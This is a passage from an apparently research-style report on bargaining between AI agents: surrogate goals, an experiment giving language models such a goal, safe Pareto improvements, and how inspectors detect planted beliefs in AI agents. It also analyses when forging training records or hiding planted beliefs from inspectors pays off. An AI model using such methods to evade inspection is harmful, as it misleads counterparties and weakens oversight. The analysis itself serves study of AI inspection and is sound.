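Defenders of surrogate goals reply that the caravan should promise more. It should work out how often it would resist if toy guns didn't exist, then resist exactly that often, and bandits should switch to toy guns only for caravans that make this stronger promise. That is hard to check because the merchant would have to know how it would have behaved in a world without toy guns. Another distortion could also arise without anyone planning it. Now that fights are harmless, the merchant might come to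 prefer tougher caravan leaders without noticing, or tougher leaders might earn more and become common.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda treats this as an open problem. The Center expects counterparts to cooperate with such arrangements only if taking part doesn't encourage anyone to demand more. It also suggests that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the surrogate goal cares about the threats it will face, so it has reason to keep its demands moderate. But a maker that sets the agent's demands first, expecting to add a surrogate goal afterward, can raise them at little risk to itself. The agent's present goals and demands wouldn't show which came first, but a record of how they were formed might.

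*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies agreements of this kind between two or more players. A safe Pareto improvement replaces a game with another that has the same strategic structure but leaves every player at least as well off in each corresponding outcome, and someone better off in at least one. In the paper's version of Chicken, two drivers each get −9 if neither swerves and 3 if both do. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. A driver who expects the other to swerve won't agree to a coin toss to decide who swerves, because the toss is worth only 3 on average.

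Their agreement instead changes every payoff v to v / 2 + 2.5. The crash becomes −2, the swerver gets 3, the winner still gets 5, and if both swerve each gets 4. Since the new payoffs are the old ones rescaled, the players should make the same choices as before, so even two drivers who both expect to win can accept the change. To turn a crash worth −9 into one worth −2, they agree in advance that if both refuse to swerve, they will crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve. The scheme relies on binding promises, and on the players treating the new game just as they would have treated the old one, which the caravan's critics doubt.

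### Testing surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumors about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. A third version contains a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

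The researchers wanted each model to give in to the burning threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one, and they estimated those rates from 20 responses per scenario. They first had to write more elaborate instructions because some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial, and others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones.

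The study compared four methods. The first was a prompt that explained the surrogate goal. The second was finetuning GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios and testing it on 32 others. The third used three separate conversations, in which the model first decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing any mention of surrogate goals. The fourth used the same three conversations, but with a model finetuned to do the rewriting.

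They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons other than a threat, such as a bush fire, to see whether the new goal affected behavior where it shouldn't.

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in behavior outside threats |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, no written reasoning | Much worse than the others | Over 10% |
| Prompt, with written reasoning | Much worse than the others | Slightly over 5% |
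| Finetuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

Oesterheld and colleagues favor the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects. When the first step finds no surrogate threat, the model answers as it would have without the new goal. The prompt lowered some models' scores on general tests, while finetuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on them. With GPT-3.5, however, the three-step method produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios, because the model often refused to rewrite the threat.

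The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were old by the time the results appeared, and the researchers did the finetuning in April 2024. The agents could only give in or refuse. A real restaurant owner might call the police or run his own advertisements, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to a money-burning threat would be.

The experiment tested how well the goal avoided interfering with other behavior, but not whether it would be credible to someone who inspected the agents before choosing which threat to make. The three-step method might do poorly on such a test, because the surrogate goal exists only in the code that passes text between the three conversations. Someone who examined the model alone, even with perfect probes, would find no special concern about burning money and might threaten the owner's restaurant instead. Finetuning puts the goal into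 the weights, where an inspector might be able to find it, but it also changes behavior more when there is no threat.

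## Noisy, costly and incomplete inspection

So far in this report, buyers and rival firms have mostly known exactly what an agent believes, and many have also known how it came to believe it. Real inspectors may see only the belief or only how it was formed, misread what they see, or decide that inspection isn't worth the expense.

### Seeing the belief, its origin, both or neither

Two earlier examples help compare these cases. In the van sale, which involves persuasion, the owner knows the truth and approves the final price, so the agent's belief matters only if it changes the buyer's estimate. A buyer with no evidence either way pays $10,500. In the Cournot market, which involves commitment, Firm A earns 1/9 with an accurate agent.

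A buyer who can inspect neither the belief nor its origin has only the agent's word. Any seller can claim to have a better offer, so a careful buyer ignores the claim and still pays $10,500. In the Cournot market, a stubborn belief that nobody can see lowers Firm A's profit to 1/12, because Firm B keeps producing 1/3.

If the inspector sees only the belief, the distortion is profitable through both routes. The buyer raises its offer to about $10,640, and Firm B cuts its output to 1/4, so Firm A earns 1/8.

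An inspector might also see only how the belief was formed, for example if the firm hands over its training files but runs the finished agent on its own servers. A buyer who finds invented sale reports in the files has no reason to raise its estimate that the offer is real. If it also counts the planting as evidence against a real offer, as in the earlier example, its estimate falls to 33% and the price to about $10,330, so the false belief loses the firm $170. A rival in the Cournot market, however, can use the same files to predict what the agent will do. If planting a belief works nine times out of ten, and the agent is otherwise accurate, Firm B's best output is about 0.256. A stubborn agent then earns about 0.122, which keeps most of the usual gain.

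| What the inspector sees | Van firm's gain from persuasion | Firm A's profit from commitment (1/9, or 0.111, if accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | 0.083 |
| The belief only | About $140 | 0.125 |
| The origin only | None, or a loss of about $170 | About 0.122 |
| Both | About $30 at most | 0.125, unless Firm B refuses to adapt |

### How slight noise can remove the advantage

Firm A's gain depends on Firm B knowing what Firm A's agent believes. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the first player loses its advantage if the second player observes its move with even slight noise.

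Kim's *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals* presents Bagwell's example, which we can read as another market with two firms. A leader makes either a large or a normal amount, and a follower then makes a small or a normal amount. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, then the follower's.

| | Follower makes a small amount | Follower makes a normal amount |
|---|---|---|
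| Leader makes a large amount | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader makes a normal amount | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the follower can't see the leader's choice, the leader does better by making the normal amount whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and also makes the normal amount, so both earn 4. If the follower can see the choice perfectly, it answers a large amount with a small one, because that earns it 2 instead of 1, and it answers a normal amount with a normal one. The leader therefore makes the large amount and earns 5.

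Now suppose the follower's reading is wrong 1% of the time, and everyone expects the leader to make the large amount. If the reading is "normal", the follower concludes that it is an error, because it is already certain that the leader made the large amount. It therefore makes the small amount whatever the reading. But then the leader can earn 6 instead of 5 by switching to the normal amount, so it won't make the large amount as everyone expected.

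If everyone instead expects the normal amount, the follower dismisses any "large" reading as an error and makes the normal amount. The leader then can't do better than making the normal amount too, so this outcome is an equilibrium. It is the only one in pure strategies, meaning that no player randomizes. The same argument holds even if the reading is wrong only one time in a million.

An owner deciding whether to plant a belief is in the leader's position. If Firm B is certain that its rival's agent is stubborn, it cuts its output even when the inspection finds an accurate agent. Firm A's owner could then leave its agent accurate, and the agent would earn 9/64 instead of 1/8.

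### Why a little doubt restores it

Bagwell's argument depends on the follower being certain. A reading that is right 99% of the time can't change the mind of a follower who is 100% sure that the leader made the large amount. If the follower is only 99% sure, the same reading, if it comes back "normal", lowers its confidence to 50%.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, object that Bagwell's conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies. They show that his game always has a mixed equilibrium, in which players randomize, and that its outcome is close to the perfect-observation outcome when the noise is small. Their proposed method for choosing between equilibria selects this one. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, report that in nearly all games with more players, there is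 likewise an equilibrium with an outcome close to at least one of the noise-free outcomes when the noise is small.

If the reading is wrong with probability e, the leader in this mixed equilibrium makes the large amount with probability 1 − e. The follower makes the small amount after every "large" reading. After a "normal" reading, it makes the small amount with probability

(1 − 4e) / (2 − 4e)

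With 1% noise, the leader makes the large amount 99% of the time, and the follower makes the small amount after 49% of "normal" readings. The leader makes the normal amount just often enough that the follower has to take a "normal" reading seriously. The leader earns about 4.99 on average with 1% noise and 4.875 with 10%, compared with 4 in Bagwell's equilibrium. In a second mixed equilibrium, the leader makes the large amount only with a probability equal to the noise rate, and it loses the advantage.

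The leader doesn't have to randomize if the follower has another reason for doubt. According to Kim, Maggi (1999) showed that the advantage returns when the leader's choice depends on private information that doesn't affect the follower's payoff. For example, suppose 10% of firms never plant beliefs because they have nobody who knows how, and all the others plant them. A "normal" reading with 1% noise then lowers the follower's confidence that the leader makes the large amount from 90% to about 8%, so the follower makes the normal amount. A leader that makes the large amount earns 4.98, and one that makes the normal amount earns 4.02. In this example, the commitment works without randomizing whenever the share of firms that never plant beliefs is larger than the error rate of the reading.

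Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, think that a follower almost always has some doubt about whether the leader is rational, what it wants or what it believes. They argue that commitment loses its value only when the follower would learn nothing useful from inspection.

In one example, the follower either sees the leader's choice perfectly or sees nothing, and it knows which. The leader earns 7 if it commits to a large amount and the follower gives way. If it cheats and makes the normal amount, it earns 6 when the follower sees this and 10 when it doesn't. With a probability p of being seen, cheating earns 10 − 4p on average, so the commitment holds if p is at least 3/4. If p is 2/3 or less, the leader gets no advantage from commitment in the only pure-strategy equilibrium, and between the two values there is no pure-strategy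 equilibrium. A commitment can therefore survive an inspection that shows nothing a quarter of the time, although in Bagwell's game a 1% chance of a wrong reading is enough to rule it out in pure strategies. Firms that rely on commitment have reason to prefer inspection tools that report when a result is inconclusive.

Kim would change the definition of equilibrium. Kim argues that when a reading would be very unlikely if the leader had done what everyone expected, the follower should be free to conclude that the leader did something else. Similarly, a reader who expects the word "memento" but finds "momentu" should suspect that the writer meant "momentum". In Bagwell's example, the follower could then believe a "normal" reading, and the leader could keep its advantage. Kim's rule also allows the outcome in which the leader loses its advantage, so it doesn't predict which one will occur.

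### What people did in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's claim with students in Berlin. They used a similar game with different payoffs, for which the formula above gives the same probabilities. In each of three sessions, 20 leaders and 20 followers played five rounds, never meeting the same opponent twice. In one session, followers saw the leader's real choice. In the other two, they got a reading that was wrong 1% of the time in one session and 10% in the other. Leaders in these two sessions wrote their choice on a sticker inside an envelope, then drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside.

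With 10% noise, only 7 of the 20 leaders committed to the large amount in the first round, compared with 15 when observation was perfect. This gives Bagwell's claim some support among beginners. By the fifth round, however, 14 leaders committed with 10% noise, the same number as with no noise, and 19 committed with 1% noise. In an extra session of ten rounds with 10% noise, 9 of the 11 leaders committed in each of the last three rounds.

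Huck and Müller think that followers treated the reading as the leader's real choice. After a reading of "large", followers in the noisy games made the normal amount only 7.5% of the time, compared with 10.4% when they saw the large amount directly. Leaders learned that followers responded this way and committed more often. The leaders' final choices were also consistent with the mixed equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens recommend, but there were too few "normal" readings to test properly whether the followers' choices were too. An AI buyer that reasons exactly by Bayes' rule might not respond to its readings as readily as these students did.

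Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, give a reason to doubt that the advantage would last. They studied populations of players who learn, imitate or copy successful strategies, using a simplified version of Bagwell's payoffs. With noise, almost all the processes they examined can end at the outcome without the advantage. For a broad class of these processes, in which players rarely experiment, this is the only long-run outcome if each population has more than 1/e members, where e is the noise level (more than 100 members at 1% noise). Only one process always led to the advantage, and they consider its assumptions about what players know somewhat unrealistic.

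The experiment lasted at most ten rounds, and the theory describes the long run, so both could be right. A firm that repeatedly copies its most profitable agents might reach the long run much sooner than a group of students would.

### When looking costs something

The followers in these models see the leader's choice for free. In Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's example, the follower earns 2 when the commitment holds, whether or not it sees that choice, so it wouldn't pay anything to look. They credit Várdy (2004) with showing that if a follower must pay even a tiny amount to look, the advantage of commitment disappears in every pure-strategy equilibrium. A follower who already knows what the leader will do has no reason to pay for confirmation, and if the follower doesn't look, the leader has no reason to keep its commitment.

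Morgan and Várdy report in *The Fragility of Commitment* that in many standard games, including competition on quantity and on price, a small cost of observing the leader's move makes the equilibrium payoffs the same as if nobody could observe it. The leader's advantage returns if players are less than fully rational, for instance if they usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes.

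The result also depends on whether the follower can buy imperfect observation. Pelosse, in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, studies contests such as lawsuits and elections, in which each side spends effort to win. The follower chooses how much precision to buy, and more precision costs more. If it buys a precision of 0.8, it sees the leader's real effort 80% of the time, and otherwise gets a random reading that it can't tell apart from a real one. When the leader is the favorite, there is an equilibrium in which the leader randomizes its effort and the follower buys some precision. The leader then earns more than it would if the follower saw everything for free. Pelosse contrasts this with contests in which the follower must either pay for perfect observation or see nothing, where the leader's advantage disappears.

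A firm that relies on commitment could avoid the problem by paying for the inspection itself. The van firm gains $1,000 when the buyer knows its agent will hold out, so it can afford to pay for the buyer's software to examine the agent.

A buyer has little reason to pay for the formation record in a persuasion case. A buyer who sees only the belief pays $10,640. One who also reads the record pays $10,820 to the 38% of such sellers whose agents learned honestly and $10,530 to the other 62%, which averages the same $10,640. As long as the buyer already allows for the share of distorted agents, the record moves money from distorting sellers to honest ones and saves the buyer nothing on average. Honest sellers therefore have more reason than buyers to pay for it. A buyer who committed to reading records and refusing to adapt could discourage firms from planting beliefs, but other buyers would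 get most of that benefit.

### Beliefs that rivals notice only sometimes

Heller and Winter's results don't require rivals to notice a bias every time, and the Cournot market gives an idea of how often is enough. Suppose Firm B notices Firm A's stubborn agent with probability p and otherwise treats it as an accurate one. Firm A then earns on average

p × 1/8 + (1 − p) × 1/12

This is more than 1/9 only if p is greater than 2/3.

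A milder bias can be profitable when rivals notice bias less often. If Firm B notices half the time, a fully stubborn agent earns about 0.104, less than an accurate agent's 0.111. But an agent who always believes that Firm B makes 2/9 would produce 7/18 and earn about 0.113. Less reliable inspection may therefore make distortions smaller without eliminating them. These figures assume that biased agents are rare, because otherwise Firm B would expect some bias even when it noticed nothing.

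How often an inspector notices something also depends on how hard the other side tries to hide it. In one evolutionary model, individuals differ in their preferences and their cognitive sophistication. Greater sophistication is costly, but in some encounters it lets an individual deceive less sophisticated opponents about its preferences and intentions. In the other encounters, both sides see each other's preferences. Essentially only efficient outcomes, those that don't waste possible gains, can be stable. Under mild extra assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable exactly when an individual would gain less by deviating from it than the effective cost of deception.

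A van firm that considers forging its training records faces a similar comparison. Hiding the origin of the belief raises the firm's gain from persuasion by $110 a van, from $30 to $140, so forgery is profitable if it costs less than $110 a sale. One convincing forgery can serve every copy of the agent, so a firm whose agent sells 500 vans could spend up to $55,000 on it. Inspectors could make forgery more expensive, for example by asking for records that the firm signed before it had any particular buyer in mind.

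### Missed distortions and false alarms

If Firm B always refuses to adapt when it finds that someone planted its rival's belief, and keeps producing 1/3, the earlier threshold for refusal applies to detection. Firm A's gain then disappears once Firm B detects the planting more than a third of the time. If Firm B refuses in only some of the cases it detects, the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of refusal must exceed a third to remove the gain. With 80% detection, Firm B must refuse in about 42% of those cases.

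If Firm B catches only a quarter of false beliefs, producing 1/3 each time it does isn't enough to deter Firm A, which still earns an average profit of about 0.115. Firm B would have to produce more than 13/36 whenever it caught one, which costs it more per refusal. Harsher refusals can thus make up for poor detection, but only up to a point. Even if Firm B responds to each false belief it catches by flooding the market and leaving Firm A with nothing, it needs to catch more than one in nine.

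Harsh refusals do more damage when the inspector is wrong. Suppose Firm A's agent produces 1/2 because it read an outdated report that Firm B had closed its factory. Nobody planted this belief, but Firm B's inspection wrongly indicates that someone did. Firm B refuses, and both firms lose profit without discouraging anyone from planting false beliefs.

False alarms become a serious problem if honest mistakes are much more common than planted beliefs. If 100 of 1,000 stubborn agents have planted beliefs and the other 900 are honestly mistaken, a test that flags 90% of the first group and 10% of the second flags 90 agents from each. Half of Firm B's refusals would then hit honest firms. A weaker test would be much worse. The reading of training order discussed earlier came out as "late" for 74% of honest firms' agents, and refusing on that evidence alone would punish all of those honest mistakes.

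Firm B doesn't need to catch every planted belief, however, so it can use a stricter standard. If it refuses only when two independent tests both flag an agent, it catches 81 of the 100 planted beliefs, still far above a third, and wrongly flags only 9 of the 900 honest mistakes. Real tests might be wrong about the same agents, in which case a second test would help less.

If the policy deters most owners and only 10 planted beliefs remain, the two tests together flag about 8 planted beliefs and 9 honest mistakes. Firm B would then find that most of its refusals were unjustified and might stop refusing, which would make planting profitable again. The follower in Bagwell's game has the same problem, because it ignores a reading once it is certain what the leader did. Firm B would have to commit to refusing even when a flag is probably wrong, or accept that some owners will keep planting beliefs.

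False alarms can also hurt a truthful agent. If the van firm really has a $10,000 offer and a false alarm leads the buyer to walk away, the firm sells for $10,000 instead of $11,000, and the buyer loses the $1,000 it would have gained from the deal. The firm could have prevented this by proving that its records were genuine.

### What a closed record tells the buyer

When sellers can open their records to buyers, refusing to do so can be evidence. Suppose four firms have records that would justify prices of $10,800, $10,700, $10,600 and $10,500, and buyers can't tell the firms apart. If nobody opens a record, buyers offer the average, $10,650. The first two firms can do better by opening theirs. Buyers then offer the two silent firms $10,550, so the third firm opens its record too, and buyers can work out what the last firm is hiding. Economists call this unraveling. *Commitment Games with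 Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) traces the result to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981 and describes several situations in which it fails.

Buyers can't treat silence as proof of distortion if they aren't sure that the silent firm could have opened its record, as Dye showed in 1985. Some van firms may have lost their training logs or never kept any. Suppose 30% of firms have no records, whether or not they are honest, and every honest firm that has records opens them. About 15% of the silent sellers are then honest, so buyers offer them roughly $45 more than they would if a record showed a distorted agent. Distorting firms can hide among honest firms that keep poor records, so requiring every firm to keep training logs would make silence more informative.

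Disclosure can also cost too much. In the van example, a firm gains at most about $290 a sale from being known as honest rather than taken for a distorter. If a cryptographic proof of training costs more than that, honest firms won't provide one, so buyers can't infer anything from its absence.

A record may also contain information that the firm has good reason to hide. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with two countries on the verge of war over some territory. Country 1 offers a division, and if Country 2 rejects it, they fight. Country 2 knows whether its army is strong, but Country 1 doesn't. Country 2 could prove its strength by letting in inspectors, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 could then make a successful surprise attack, which it wouldn't risk if it had to guess. So Country 2 may keep the inspectors out even when it is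 strong. If Country 1 thinks Country 2 is unlikely enough to be strong, it offers less than a strong Country 2 would accept, and they go to war.

A van firm might have a similar problem if its sale reports proved that its agent had learned honestly but also showed that the firm needed cash by Friday. A buyer who treated every closed record as a sign of distortion would be wrong about this firm.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure as a remedy. Each player submits a device, such as a computer program, that chooses an action and whether to reveal private information based on the other players' devices. Country 2's device could reveal its strength only to a device that is bound to accept an agreed division and not to attack the weak point. Otherwise, it would reveal nothing and take whatever action punishes the other side most. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices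 can support any feasible result, including any efficient one, that leaves each player at least as well off as it would expect to be under that punishment. The war example shows that being able to disclose without conditions doesn't always achieve this.

Two programs that each wait to see whether the other will disclose could wait forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs simulate each other, but with a small probability they disclose and cooperate without checking. A shared random signal makes both programs do this at the same moment, so the simulation eventually stops. A cheating player can exploit this, but if the probability is 1%, it can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

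Showing such a program to the other side may also reveal the private information inside it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both AIs in a sealed environment, where they can read each other fully but can report only what their devices allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the system deletes everything inside. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no current AI system or human institution has the transparency and commitment abilities their framework requires. Separately trained neural networks may also be unable to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

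With devices like these, the van firm could open its record only to buyers whose software is bound to pay the halfway price, whatever else the record shows. A buyer could offer $11,000 only to sellers whose devices open the record and show that their agents learned honestly. The buyer's rule gives firms that rely on commitment a reason to hide how they planted a belief, which they would otherwise be glad to show.

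DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that each player knows its own private information, but an agent with a planted belief may not know where the belief came from. The van agent thinks its sale reports are genuine, so it, unlike its owner, has no reason to keep them from the buyer. If the agent has access to its own training files, the buyer may be more likely to get them from the agent than from the owner.
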